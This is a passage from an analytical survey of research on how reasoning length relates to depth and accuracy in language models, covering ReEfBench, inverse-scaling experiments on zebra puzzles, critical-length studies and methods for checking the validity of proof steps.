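Models that write more tend to reach deeper conclusions, but models that write the same amount can reach very different depths. In *ReEfBench*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models, most of them from 2025, the same branching proofs to work through in a single response. On the hardest problems, the rank correlation between a model's average number of tokens and the depth it reached was 0.56. Yet four of the models, which averaged 3,400 or 3,500 tokens, reached average depths of 4.90, 5.56, 9.96 and 10.27 out of a possible 11.

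### How ReEfBench measures depth

Fu and colleagues borrow the physics formula W = P·t (work equals power times time). They use W for the depth a response reaches, t for the number of tokens, and P for efficiency, or depth gained per token. Rechecking a finished result five times increases t but not W.

Their generator builds each problem backward. It starts with a conclusion about invented categories, picks an inference rule that could produce it, and writes down the statements that rule requires. It then treats each of these statements as a new conclusion and repeats the process until the proof tree has the requested number of layers. The statements in the last layer become the premises. The generator uses four rules: modus ponens, joining two statements with "and", taking one part out of an "and" statement, and weakening "A" to "A or B". It also adds one distractor per layer. The test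 has 100 problems at each depth from 3 to 11. As in ProLong, the proofs branch, and the number of premises grows roughly exponentially with depth.

The models answer in ordinary prose, so a parser has to find the logical statements. It splits each response into sentences, then uses a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to extract the statements and separate asserted statements from those only planned for examination. The language model also marks sentences that reconsider earlier work. To test the parser, three people labelled 1,000 samples from five models, agreeing 95.1% of the time. The parser's F1 score against their labels was 94.3%. F1 combines the share of the parser's labels that are right with the share of the human labels that the parser found.

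The parser doesn't judge the logic. An ordinary program tries to prove each asserted statement from the premises, and a statement it can't prove gets no depth. A premise has depth 0, and a derived statement is one layer deeper than the deepest statement it depends on. In the longer version of the Ines problem, which asks whether she is a prizewinner, the depths are:

- "Ines is a night owl": 1
- "Ines is a tea drinker" and "Ines is a cyclist": 2, because both follow from her being a night owl
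- "Ines is a chess player": 3
- "Ines is a chess player and a cyclist": 4, one more than the larger of 3 and 2
- "Ines is a prizewinner": 5

The same proof had four layers earlier because the prizewinner rule could use both facts directly. ReEfBench counts joining them as a separate inference.

Suppose a response states that Ines is a night owl, a tea drinker, a chess player and a swimmer, and then concludes that nobody can tell whether she is a prizewinner. The program discards the claim about swimming. The deepest correct statement is the one about chess, so the response's reached depth is 3, although its answer is wrong.

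If a correct statement isn't in the stored solution, the program estimates its depth by comparing the premises the statement needs with those needed for statements in the solution. It uses the depth of the shallowest match, so it can assign too low a depth to a valid step outside the solution.

### Results on the hardest problems

These are averages at level 11. The tokens per level are the token count divided by the reached depth, rounded to the nearest ten.

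| Model | Reached depth | Tokens | Tokens per level | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-thinking | 10.54 | 16,800 | 1,590 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking on | 10.27 | 3,500 | 340 | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 9.96 | 3,400 | 340 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.04 | 3,700 | 410 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking on | 8.74 | 1,900 | 220 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking off | 7.82 | 1,400 | 180 | 32% |
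| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 4.80 | 6,000 | 1,250 | 3% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 4.70 | 700 | 150 | 2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 reached almost the same depth as Qwen3-235B-thinking with about a fifth of the tokens. Fu and colleagues conclude from results like this that deep reasoning doesn't require long output. The result supports that conclusion for depth, at least if the two models' token counts are comparable.

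However, tokens per level is a poor measure on its own. Qwen3-4B used the fewest tokens per level in the table, but it got almost every problem wrong. It stopped in the early layers, which take less work than later ones.

The two specialized Qwen3-235B models are the clearest example of how many tokens it takes to reach the last levels. The thinking version wrote 13,400 more tokens than the Instruct version and got 0.58 levels deeper, which is about 23,000 tokens for each extra level. That is a small gain in depth for so many tokens, but its accuracy was 51%, compared with 30% for the Instruct version. A small gain in average depth can correspond to a large gain in accuracy when most responses are already close to the conclusion.

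Fu and colleagues also report that the gap in depth between long and short reasoning has shrunk to under 10% in newer models, including 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.6% for the two specialized Qwen3-235B models. They present these as level-11 figures, but the numbers match averages over all nine levels. Averaging makes the gap look much smaller, since a level-3 problem has a maximum depth of 3, which nearly every model can reach. At level 11, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 31% deeper with thinking on, and its accuracy roughly doubled. Even on the averages, five of the ten newer pairs differ by more than 10%.

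### How a model can reach depth 10 and still be wrong

Reached depth depends only on the deepest correct statement in a response, but a proof needs all its branches. If a model works out that Ines is a chess player but misses that she is a cyclist, it has finished the longer branch and still can't prove that she is a prizewinner. In a level 11 ReEfBench problem, a model can derive one statement in layer 10 and miss another that the final inference needs.

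On average, the wrong responses came close to the conclusion. Claude Opus 4.5 got 63% of these problems right (Fu and colleagues give 62% in their text and 63% in their results table). If every correct response reached depth 11, the correct ones contributed 0.63 × 11 = 6.93 to the average of 10.27. The other 37% contributed the remaining 3.34, so they averaged about 9.0 layers. If some correct responses never wrote out the conclusion, the wrong ones got deeper still. The same calculation gives 10.1 layers for the wrong responses from Qwen3-235B-thinking, which is within one layer of the conclusion.

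Missing a branch is probably not the only cause, because Fu and colleagues stopped reasoning models at 24,000 tokens. A model that averages 16,800 is likely to hit that limit on some problems before it gives an answer.

On ReEfBench, Qwen3-30B in thinking mode reached an average depth of 7.28 but got none of the 100 hardest problems right, which is worse than guessing between "true" and "false". The generator builds only conclusions that follow from the premises, so the right answer is apparently always "true". A model that answers "false" whenever it loses track of the proof is then marked wrong every time. This makes accuracy on ReEfBench more comparable to accuracy on ProLong's provable questions than to ProLong's overall accuracy.

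A response can also reach full depth without deriving the conclusion, because the program checks only whether the premises prove a statement. A lucky guess that Ines is a prizewinner would score 5. Machine-checked proofs, by contrast, test the steps themselves. Parsing mistakes can inflate the score too. If the parser misreads one planned statement as an assertion, that statement can set the maximum for the whole response. Longer responses give more opportunities for this, which could make writing more look somewhat more useful than it is.

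### Four groups of models

Fu and colleagues grouped the models by their depth and cost scores at level 11, using k-means clustering, which divides points into a chosen number of groups around their averages. The cost score combines the token count with the number of planning statements and rechecking sentences.

| Group | Their name for it | Models | Average depth | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
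| Deep, very long responses | Deep Wanderer | 1 | 10.54 | 16,800 |
| Deep, moderate length | Effective Solver | 8 | 9.40 | 3,100 |
| Shallow, long responses | Hollow Mimic | 5 | 5.70 | 4,200 |
| Shallow, short responses | Lazy Guesser | 11 | 5.03 | 1,200 |

The averages give more weight to models that are typical of their group. Qwen3-235B-thinking is the only model in the first group. It derived more distinct correct statements than any other model and repeated itself the most, so it seems to have reached the conclusion by exploring widely. Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking on found about half as many distinct statements by Fu and colleagues' score, and it repeated itself much less.

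The shallow models with long responses wrote 3.5 times as much as those with short ones, but both groups scored 0.09 out of 1 for the number of distinct correct statements they found. Most of the extra text therefore added no new conclusions. Fu and colleagues describe this as an imitation of reasoning, in which planning and rechecking appear in the right places without leading to progress. The lack of distinct conclusions is better evidence for this than their score for whether such sentences lead to progress, which is about the same for this group (0.42) as for the deep models with responses of moderate length (0.40).

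The group names are misleading as judgments of ability. Both thinking versions of Qwen3-30B are Effective Solvers, yet neither solved any problem at level 11. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off is a Lazy Guesser, yet it got 33% right, more than Qwen3-235B-Instruct. Fu and colleagues chose four groups in advance to match the four corners of a chart of depth against cost, and they acknowledge that the boundaries are fuzzy. The scores are also relative to the highest value among the 25 models, so adding a model could change the other models' scores.

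### When difficulty rises and the response doesn't get longer

Fu and colleagues also followed each model from level 3 to level 11 and found that the successful models wrote more as the problems got harder. Some of the others stopped writing more, and the depth of their conclusions levelled off. A few wrote less on harder problems. Qwen3-4B in thinking mode averaged about 2,700 tokens across all levels but 1,700 on the hardest, where its depth also fell. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off wrote more, but its conclusions did not get correspondingly deeper.

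Newer models show some of these patterns on ProLong. Al-Negheimish and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6's output was longest at around depth 16 and then got shorter, and that Qwen3.6-27B's was longest at depths 8 to 10 and then settled at about 40,000 tokens, half its limit. Only the Qwen3.5 models, which often ran out of tokens, kept writing more as depth increased.

Fu and colleagues suggest mixed training as one explanation, in which developers train one model to give both long and short reasoning. The original Qwen3-235B, which could do either, reached 8.54 with 4,100 tokens in thinking mode, well below the separate thinking model on both measures. The same was true of a 30B pair (7.28 against 8.58) and a 32B pair (6.14 for Qwen3-32B against 7.12 for the older QwQ-32B). In all three pairs, the model trained only for long reasoning kept extending its responses further as problems got harder.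 Accuracy at level 11 is less consistent. The separate thinking model was far ahead at 235B (51% against 14%), but both models scored 0% at 30B, and the mixed model was slightly ahead at 32B (4% against 1%).

The models in each pair differ in more than the mixture. The separate 235B model came out three months after the original, and Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops these models, describes it as having an "increased thinking length", so its long responses were at least partly intended. In a statement quoted by the cloud provider Nebius (2025), the team said it was abandoning the combined mode "so we can get the best quality possible". But Qwen combined the modes again in Qwen3.5, and Claude Opus 4.5, which also has both, reached 10.27. Mixed training may be harder to get right, but the evidence doesn't show that it necessarily limits depth.

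### Small models that copy the length

DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B is a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on the larger model's output. At level 11, it wrote more than DeepSeek-R1 (6,000 tokens per problem compared with 3,700) but reached a shallower depth (4.80 compared with 9.04).

Fu and colleagues examined this more closely in the Qwen3 family, where a 32B model supervised the training of models with 14B, 8B and 4B parameters. On easier problems, the 8B and 4B models produced more rechecking sentences than the 32B teacher. The study counted a rechecking sentence as effective if a new or deeper correct statement appeared within the next five sentences. By this standard, the quality of rechecking fell with each reduction in model size. Fu and colleagues found that only the 14B model matched the teacher in both behaviour and depth, and propose 14B as a critical size.

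Their level-11 results make that threshold less convincing. The 14B model reached a depth of 4.90 in thinking mode and 6.38 with thinking off, so the longer reasoning made its conclusions shallower while using more than twice as many tokens. The 32B model reached 6.14 in thinking mode. Thinking mode also added no meaningful depth for the 8B model (4.52 against 4.50) or the 4B model (4.38 against 4.70). A threshold based on four sizes from one family might not hold for other models.

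A small model that reaches only shallow conclusions on these problems may still be able to make many inferences in a row. In Islam and colleagues' test of unbranched chains, the same 7B DeepSeek model answered 19 of 20 correctly at 128 links, though a shortcut may have helped it. ReEfBench requires a model to find many premises and combine separate branches, which may be where the small models fail.

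### What the comparison leaves out

The token counts for the Claude models may not measure the same thing as those for the open models. Anthropic's developer guide *Extended thinking* explains that Claude 4 models return a summary of their reasoning, and that the billed token count differs from the visible one. Fu and colleagues don't specify which count they used. If the 3,500 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 are the visible ones, it wrote more than the table suggests, and its advantage over Qwen3-235B-thinking is smaller. The parser may also have missed statements omitted from the summary, which would lower the reached depth of the Claude models.

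Some reasoning never appears as text. A model can skip steps and write only the result, which lowers its tokens per level, or abandon a correct line of reasoning before writing it down, which lowers its reached depth. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate only the text a model produces. Recent models could leave more of their reasoning unwritten. *The NCRI domains* describes a collection of tests that models must answer with the chain of thought turned off, and calls the amount that Astra, an OpenAI model, can do this way "concerning".

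The depth averages are also less precise than two decimal places imply. Of the 25 averages at level 11, 24 are multiples of 0.02, which suggests that each comes from 50 problems, not 100. The 0.27-level gap between Qwen3-235B-thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 could easily be due to chance, unlike the gap of more than five levels between either of them and the 7B model.

The logic is also narrow, since the four rules never require a solver to reason from negated statements, make a provisional assumption or show that a question has no answer. On problems that require any of these, a long search might help more than it does here.

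The models differ in more than how much they write. Claude Opus 4.5 might reach deep conclusions with few tokens because it is a stronger model, and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B might write so much because it is not making progress. Neither result shows what would happen if either model wrote more or less on the same problem.

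## Does the same model do better when it reasons longer?

On deductive puzzles, asking a model to reason longer usually makes it more accurate or has no clear effect. But when the same model answers one puzzle several times with no instruction about length, its longer answers are less accurate than its shorter ones. Most other experiments on reasoning length use arithmetic and mathematics, so they are weaker evidence about deduction.

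### Hard problems cause both long responses and errors

A plot of length against accuracy across many problems can't show what extra reasoning does, because hard problems lead models both to write more and to make more mistakes. Suppose a model answers an easy problem and a hard problem 100 times each, with these invented results:

| | Shorter 50 responses | Longer 50 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 500 tokens on average, 45 right | 1,000 tokens on average, 49 right |
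| Hard problem | 3,000 tokens on average, 15 right | 6,000 tokens on average, 25 right |

On each problem, the longer responses are more accurate. But if we pool all 200 responses, the correct ones average about 2,000 tokens and the wrong ones about 3,900, which makes long reasoning look harmful. The wrong responses are longer only because most of them come from the hard problem.

Real data show the same gap. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, gave mathematics questions to two small reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters each. On MATH, a set of competition problems, one model averaged 6,106 tokens on wrong answers and 2,460 on right ones. The other averaged 6,521 on wrong answers and 2,907 on right ones. These figures alone don't show whether either model would have done better by writing less. The study's 8,000-token limit probably cut off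 many of the wrong answers.

### Varying the length on a fixed problem

To remove the effect of difficulty, a researcher has to compare responses to the same problem. One way is to collect several responses to each problem, rank them from shortest to longest, and compare the accuracy of all the shortest responses with that of all the second-shortest, and so on. Every rank then contains the same problems.

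When a model is run many times on the same problem, it still chooses how long to reason, so a response can still be long because the model made a mistake. Suppose the model makes a mistake in 30 of 100 runs, spends 3,000 extra tokens trying to recover in each, and succeeds in half of them. If the other 70 runs are right 90% of the time, the long runs are much less accurate, at 50%, even though the extra tokens corrected 15 runs that would otherwise have failed.

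Researchers can avoid this by setting the length themselves. They can request a number of tokens in the prompt or use the effort setting that some developers provide, typically low, medium or high. Neither method controls length exactly. Models follow requests loosely, and the wording of a request may change how a model reasons as well as how much it writes.

### Constraint puzzles

The most direct evidence on deduction comes from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). Inverse scaling means that performance gets worse as some resource increases, in this case the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers. The researchers built most of their tasks to provoke this effect, but for deduction they used 200 existing zebra puzzles from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tests.

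These are logic grid puzzles like those in ZebraLogic. One describes five people in a row who differ in name, favourite food and other attributes. Its clues include "The person who likes pizza is not the person who likes carnations", and the solver must give the position of the person who likes salmon. The grids range from 5×5 to 8×8, and all but the 8×8 puzzles include distracting clues.

Gema and colleagues tested nine reasoning models in two main ways:

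- **Natural length.** The prompt asked for step-by-step analysis and didn't mention length. Each model answered every puzzle five times, and the researchers ranked the five responses by length.
- **Requested length.** The prompt gave Claude and the open models a token budget, which ranged up to 16,384, and told them to use all of it. For OpenAI's models, the researchers used the low, medium and high effort settings. Each model answered every puzzle three times at each budget.

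The two designs gave different results:

| Model | Longer responses at natural length | Larger requested budget or effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Less accurate | More accurate |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Less accurate | More accurate overall, with a dip at middle lengths |
| o3-mini | Less accurate | More accurate |
| o3, o4-mini, Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B | Less accurate | No clear trend |
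| DeepSeek-R1 | Less accurate | Flat or no clear trend |

The results for requested length come from the paper's appendix, and some other passages conflict with them. For example, the main text describes a pronounced decline for DeepSeek-R1, and another part of the appendix describes a decline for o3.

The paper shows accuracies only in plots, but its rule for calling a trend gives a rough idea of how large the declines were. Accuracy had to change by more than 2 points, and the 95% confidence intervals could not overlap. With 200 puzzles at each rank and accuracy near 50%, each interval extends about 7 points either way, so a decline would have to be about 14 points to meet the rule. The declines at natural length were therefore probably substantial.

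### Does long reasoning cause the errors?

To explain the declines, Gema and colleagues read the shortest and longest responses. Models worked through the clues systematically in the shortest ones, but in the longest they tested one hypothesis after another, tried every possible arrangement and repeatedly doubted deductions they had already made. The researchers conclude that this self-doubt distracts models from solving the puzzle, and suggest that an explicit budget may keep them from exploring so aimlessly.

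Their description also fits the opposite explanation, that an early error causes the long response. They note that the excessive testing was most common when models were trying to resolve contradictions. A solvable puzzle has no contradictions, so a model that runs into one has either tested an assumption that turned out to be false or made a mistake. If it made a mistake, the error came first and the model used the extra tokens to try to find it.

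The results for requested length support this second explanation. If long reasoning itself caused the errors, asking for more of it should have lowered accuracy. Instead, four of the nine models improved and most of the others showed no clear trend. The Claude models may have improved partly because they did no reasoning at the lowest budget. OpenAI's models have no such setting, so o3-mini's improvement came from reasoning more, not from starting to reason.

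The wording of the request also affected the results. In a third version of the experiment, the prompt gave a budget but added that the model didn't need to use all of it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 still improved with larger budgets, but o3-mini and o4-mini now got worse.

Extra reasoning can reduce accuracy in other tasks, though. Gema and colleagues also gave the models trivial counting questions, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, and surrounded them with irrelevant probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% as the requested reasoning budget grew. Because the researchers varied the budget themselves, a difficult problem or an early mistake can't explain the drop. The answer was obvious from the start, so further reasoning mostly gave the model more opportunities to bring in the probabilities.

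Distractors may also matter in the puzzles. o3 clearly improved with more effort only on the 8×8 grids, the one size without distracting clues. But these were also the largest puzzles, which require the most deductions, so either difference could explain the improvement.

### Effort settings and thinking modes

Results from other deductive tests also vary by model. High reasoning effort barely helped gpt-oss-120b with Juran and colleagues' longest proofs. On the hardest ReEfBench problems, turning thinking on roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy but made Qwen3-14B's conclusions shallower.

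One plausible reason for the difference is that a model missing a branch of the proof can find it by reasoning longer. Extra reasoning helps less if the model has misjudged the problem, as gpt-oss-120b did when it overlooked premises in the text.

Turning thinking on changes more than the length of the reasoning, because developers train models to reason differently in that mode. Comparing effort settings isolates length better, since the model reasons at every setting, but a high setting may also encourage the model to check its work or consider alternatives. These comparisons therefore show what a user gains by choosing a setting, but they don't isolate the effect of a given number of additional tokens.

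### The 2024 experiment on longer examples

An early experiment suggested that more reasoning steps meant higher accuracy. In *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with GPT-3.5, which had no separate thinking mode. They lengthened the worked examples in its prompt without adding new information, using steps that repeated the question, explained a word, summarized the current state, wrote an equation or checked the answer. The model then imitated the longer examples.

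Adding up to six reasoning steps to the examples in the prompt raised accuracy, from 65.8% to 78.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Merging steps in the examples removed most of the benefit of including examples. Even without examples, adding "you must think more steps" to the usual instruction to think step by step raised accuracy on GSM8K from 64.1% to 76.1%.

Five of the eight test sets covered arithmetic, one tested commonsense reasoning, and two were symbolic tasks: joining the last letters of names, and tracking whether a coin is heads up after each of several people flips it or leaves it alone. None was a proof-style deductive test. Accuracy on the coin task, the closest to deduction, rose from 93% to 99%.

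The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Jin and colleagues reported the result for the number of steps that worked best on each set. Even so, longer examples lowered accuracy in a few cases. On the letter task with one type of prompt, for example, it fell from 73.5% to 71.2%.

Examples have a different effect on more recent reasoning models. In Ge and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, worked examples could make a response shorter. Experiments since 2024 have also tested much longer responses, and in many of them accuracy peaks at some length and then falls.

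### Where accuracy peaks

Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, asked which features of a problem determine the reasoning length at which accuracy peaks. They described their tasks as deterministic finite automata, which are abstract machines with a fixed set of states. Each machine starts in one state and reads a sequence of symbols, and a fixed rule determines its next state from its current state and the symbol it reads. The answer depends on whether it ends in a state designated as accepting.

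For example, an automaton that checks whether the string 00110 contains an even number of 1s needs only two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", stays in the same state when it reads a 0, and switches when it reads a 1. After each digit, its state is even, even, odd, even and even, so the answer is yes.

This gives two measures of difficulty. The run length is the number of transitions, including any that lead back to the same state. It is 5 here because the string has five symbols. The size is the number of states, which is 2. A longer string increases the run length but not the size. Asking whether the number of 1s is divisible by three increases the size to 3 but doesn't change the run length.

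Lee and colleagues built ten tasks in which they could vary both measures, and tested 15 models on them. Two of the tasks are deductive. LogicalDeduction uses the ordering puzzles described earlier, where the number of objects sets the size and the number of steps sets the run length. In Web of Lies, the model uses statements about who tells the truth to decide whether a particular person does. The other eight tasks include arithmetic, tracking swapped objects, checking brackets and predicting the output of short programs.

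They then grouped each model's responses by length and found the length with the highest accuracy, which they call the critical length. Each combination of task and model had one. Reasoning models had longer critical lengths than ordinary models.

Lee and colleagues report correlations for 11 models. The critical length increased with run length in all of them, with correlations from 0.60 to 0.96 and an average of about 0.8. Its correlation with the number of states averaged only 0.23, but ranged from −0.88 for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-32B, so the number of states may matter for some models. Lee and colleagues suggest that models use the extra tokens to keep track of the current state, which takes longer when there are more transitions. They also suggest that models may use shortcuts instead of representing the whole automaton, which would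 explain why its size matters so little on average.

The researchers used the critical length to improve accuracy. They predicted it with a linear formula from a problem's run length and number of states, then kept only the responses whose length was close to the prediction. Accuracy rose by up to 3.8 points for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, which stayed at 55.2%. DeepSeek-R1 went from 94.3% to 97.0% and o3-mini from 96.3% to 97.5%.

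The critical length is not necessarily the length a model should aim for. Lee and colleagues didn't request particular lengths, and where possible they had the models always pick the likeliest next token, which gives nearly the same response each time. The lengths therefore differ mainly because the problems differ. Comparing problems with the same run length and number of states removes much of the variation in difficulty, but the harder problems in each group could still produce both the longest responses and the most errors.

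Filtering by length can work even if that is the whole explanation, because it only requires unusual lengths to be a sign of error. Some of the gain may also come from discarding every response to a hard problem, which would raise the accuracy of the remaining responses without producing better answers.

### Repeated answers to mathematics questions

In mathematics, researchers have compared many responses to the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the results. Su and colleagues collected ten responses per question from their two small models and ranked them by length. Accuracy was highest for the shortest response in one of the four combinations of model and test set, the second shortest in two, and the fourth shortest in the other. In every combination, the shortest response was correct for more than 60% of questions.

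The researchers also trained the models to prefer the shorter of two generated responses to each question, whether or not it was right. Responses became roughly 30% to 60% shorter, and accuracy fluctuated without falling much. Most of the reduction came from wrong answers, but right answers also became 10% to 25% shorter. This is better evidence that some of the reasoning was unnecessary, because the researchers caused the change in length.

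However, the same two models sometimes wrote too little, which Su and colleagues call underthinking. DeepSeek's distilled model averaged 6,500 tokens on the MATH questions that both models always got wrong, and 7,387 on those that it always got wrong but the other model sometimes got right. The first group is presumably harder, so a model that adjusted its length to difficulty should have written more on it.

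The pattern is similar with more and larger models. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 responses per question from ten reasoning models, using questions in competition mathematics and graduate-level science. They subtracted each question's average length and average accuracy before calculating correlations, so that only differences between responses to the same question counted. Shorter responses were more accurate for most models, and the relationship was stronger on harder mathematics questions.

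Feng and colleagues then tested whether abandoned attempts were part of the cause. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each response into a diagram of steps and mark the abandoned branches. The share of steps in these branches predicted errors better than length did. When they sampled 64 responses per question on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and picked the one with the smallest share, accuracy was 5 to 13 points higher than with a random pick.

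Next, they edited the reasoning. They took responses that had ended in a wrong answer, cut them off after a failed branch, and had the model continue from there eight times. They also had it continue from a version without the branch and from one with a short summary in its place. These are the shares of continuations that reached the right answer when they edited the last failed branch:

| Model | Branch left in | Branch deleted | Branch summarized |
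|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

A failed attempt therefore makes later reasoning worse even after the model has given up on it. This supports a middle position on the zebra puzzles, in which an early mistake may make a response long and the text of the failed attempts may then make recovery harder. But the effect on ordinary responses is probably smaller than in the table, because the researchers edited only responses that had gone wrong, where the failed branches were likely to be especially misleading. They also didn't test deductive puzzles.

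### An argument for a best length

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, offer a reason why there should be a best reasoning length. They treat reasoning as a series of choices. A model that answers immediately has to pick one answer from many possibilities, while a model that reasons first makes several choices in turn, each among fewer options. More steps make each choice easier but add more chances for error.

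They argue that the error in a single choice among m options grows in proportion to m^(2/d), where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the input. They also assume that the errors of successive steps add up, which gives an upper limit on the total. With d = 2, the error of one choice is simply proportional to the number of options. For a question with 64 possible answers, the totals are:

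| Steps | Options per step | Relative error (steps × options) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 17 |

The fractions arise when several routes lead to the same answer. Twelve two-way choices give 4,096 routes to only 64 answers, so each step rules out less than half of the remaining answers.

In general, the best number of options per step is e^(d/2), or about 2.7 when d = 2, and the best number of steps is (2/d) × ln N for N possible answers, or about 4.2 in this example. If a model's steps each involve more options than the best number, as with three steps of four options, splitting them further reduces the error until they reach that number. If they already involve fewer, as with six steps of two options, adding steps increases the error.

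The argument depends on errors being permanent, but a reasoning model can go back and correct a mistake, so an additional step can remove an error as well as add one. The argument also assumes that the model can identify the plausible next steps and only has to choose among them. In a deductive problem with many premises, finding the relevant ones may be the harder part.

Nadgir and colleagues tested the theory on small models they trained. In one task, which is close to a simple deductive test, the model had to work out whether a statement was true by following a chain in which each statement either matched the previous one or was its opposite. As the theory predicts, extra depth hurt when the problem offered few options at each step and helped when it offered more.

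Their tests on full-size language models all used mathematics. They varied the instructions to make Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3 write more or less, and errors were usually lowest at a middle length. They also divided AIME problems into four groups by how much DeepSeek-V3 wrote, choosing the boundaries that gave the clearest signal. Even so, the group with the longest responses had no clear best length. They acknowledge that these experiments don't definitively prove that a best length exists.

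The theory also predicts that the best length gets shorter as models become larger and more capable, because a stronger model can handle more options in one step. But when Lee and colleagues compared types of training, accuracy peaked at longer responses for the reasoning models than for the ordinary ones, even though the reasoning models were generally more accurate. Training a model to reason at length may therefore increase the amount of reasoning it can use productively, which the theory doesn't take into account.

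## Are the steps behind a right answer valid and needed?

Right answers often come with invalid or unnecessary steps, but estimates of how often this happens depend on who or what checks the steps. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, found that only 13.1% of DeepSeek-R1's solutions were valid in every step. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, put the figure above 96% for the same model on one of their test sets. The two papers used different problems and definitions of a valid step.

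### Right labels without a proof

Suppose a model finds a valid proof for some share of problems and guesses on the rest. If that share falls from 90% to 30% as problems get longer, accuracy falls from 95% to 65% on a test with two labels and from 93% to 53% on a test with three. Accuracy therefore falls by only 30 or 40 points when the share of problems with a valid proof falls by 60.

Guessing also distorts step counts. Suppose a model proves 60 of 100 conclusions in ten steps each, then gives up on the other 40 after two steps and guesses, getting half of them right. Its 80 right answers average eight steps, even though every proof took ten.

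A flawed argument can also reach the right label. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had to judge the statement "Fiona is not big". It argued instead that Anne is big, and its answer was right only because both statements are true. Zheng and colleagues also found that models often answer "false" when uncertain, which is the right label whenever the statement is false.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* introduced ProofGrid, a test that measures how much such lucky labels affect scores. In one task, models judged whether each of 300 written proofs was correct, and half of them were. GPT-4o was right 51% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. When it also had to identify the first error in each proof it called incorrect, its score fell to 23%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell only from 97% to 94%.

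### Comparing a response with a known proof

In 2022, Saparov and He kept the language of PrOntoQA simple enough to check steps automatically. Each problem has one intended proof, and a parser can turn each sentence of a response back into logic. A program then checks whether the sentence follows from earlier ones, whether deriving it takes exactly one rule application, and whether it belongs to the intended proof.

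They counted a proof as correct if some path of acceptable steps led from the premises to the conclusion, so a correct proof could contain invalid steps elsewhere. Answer accuracy matched proof accuracy poorly when every step on the path had to be a single rule application from the intended proof. It matched better when they allowed models to skip steps. They concluded that answer accuracy was a good measure of reasoning ability.

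That conclusion is based on GPT-3 models and on problems with a single line of reasoning. If a problem has several proofs, comparing a model's steps with only one of them would penalize the model for using another valid proof.

### People and language models as judges

People can follow a proof whatever its wording or line of reasoning, but checking by hand is slow. He and Roy scored LogicTree's proofs by hand, and Zheng and colleagues had three authors label the steps in 600 of 10,830 responses.

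Zhou and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to do most of this checking in a framework called FineLogic. The model judges whether each step is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from the statements the step cites, and atomic, meaning that it uses exactly one rule. Its judgments agreed with human labels more than 98% of the time on 200 steps. FineLogic also counts a step as relevant if a later step uses its conclusion.

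These are the shares of solutions in which every step passed:

| Model | All valid | All relevant | All atomic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 56.2% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.1% | 33.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5% | 17.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training on written proofs | 40.9% | 8.5% | 13.0% |

With the same style of prompt, which included worked examples, GPT-4o's answer accuracy was between 58% and 99% on four test sets, far above 7.6%. But most steps can be valid even when few solutions are fully valid. If each of ten steps is independently valid 77% of the time, only about 7% of solutions have no invalid step.

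Training the small Llama model on proofs in ordinary language made its solutions fully valid much more often and raised its answer accuracy on FLD from 41.0% to 67.5%. It also made the model write more steps that it never used. Validity can therefore improve while relevance declines, and a single score for reasoning quality would hide this.

### Translating the response for a theorem prover

Zheng and colleagues built a system, MATP, that leaves the logical judgment to a theorem prover. It works in four stages:

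1. GPT-4o translates the premises, the model's reasoning steps and the conclusion into first-order logic.
2. The prover Vampire tests whether the premises prove each step, refute it or do neither.
3. The program collects the proved steps, leaving out any that follow from those it has already collected, and tests whether they settle the question by themselves.
4. It sorts the response by whether the answer is right, whether every step is right, and whether the steps contain a valid proof.

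Responses with right answers fall into four classes, and only one has both a valid proof and no wrong steps. The others have a valid proof and some wrong steps, correct steps that don't form a proof, or wrong steps and no proof.

MATP's labels for steps were much closer to the human labels than the labels from language models acting as judges. On ProofWriter, its F1 score was 91%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for DeepSeek-R1. The two models often rejected correct steps that depended on several unstated inferences. GPT-4.1 mini probably did better in FineLogic because it only had to judge whether one conclusion followed from the few statements cited in that step.

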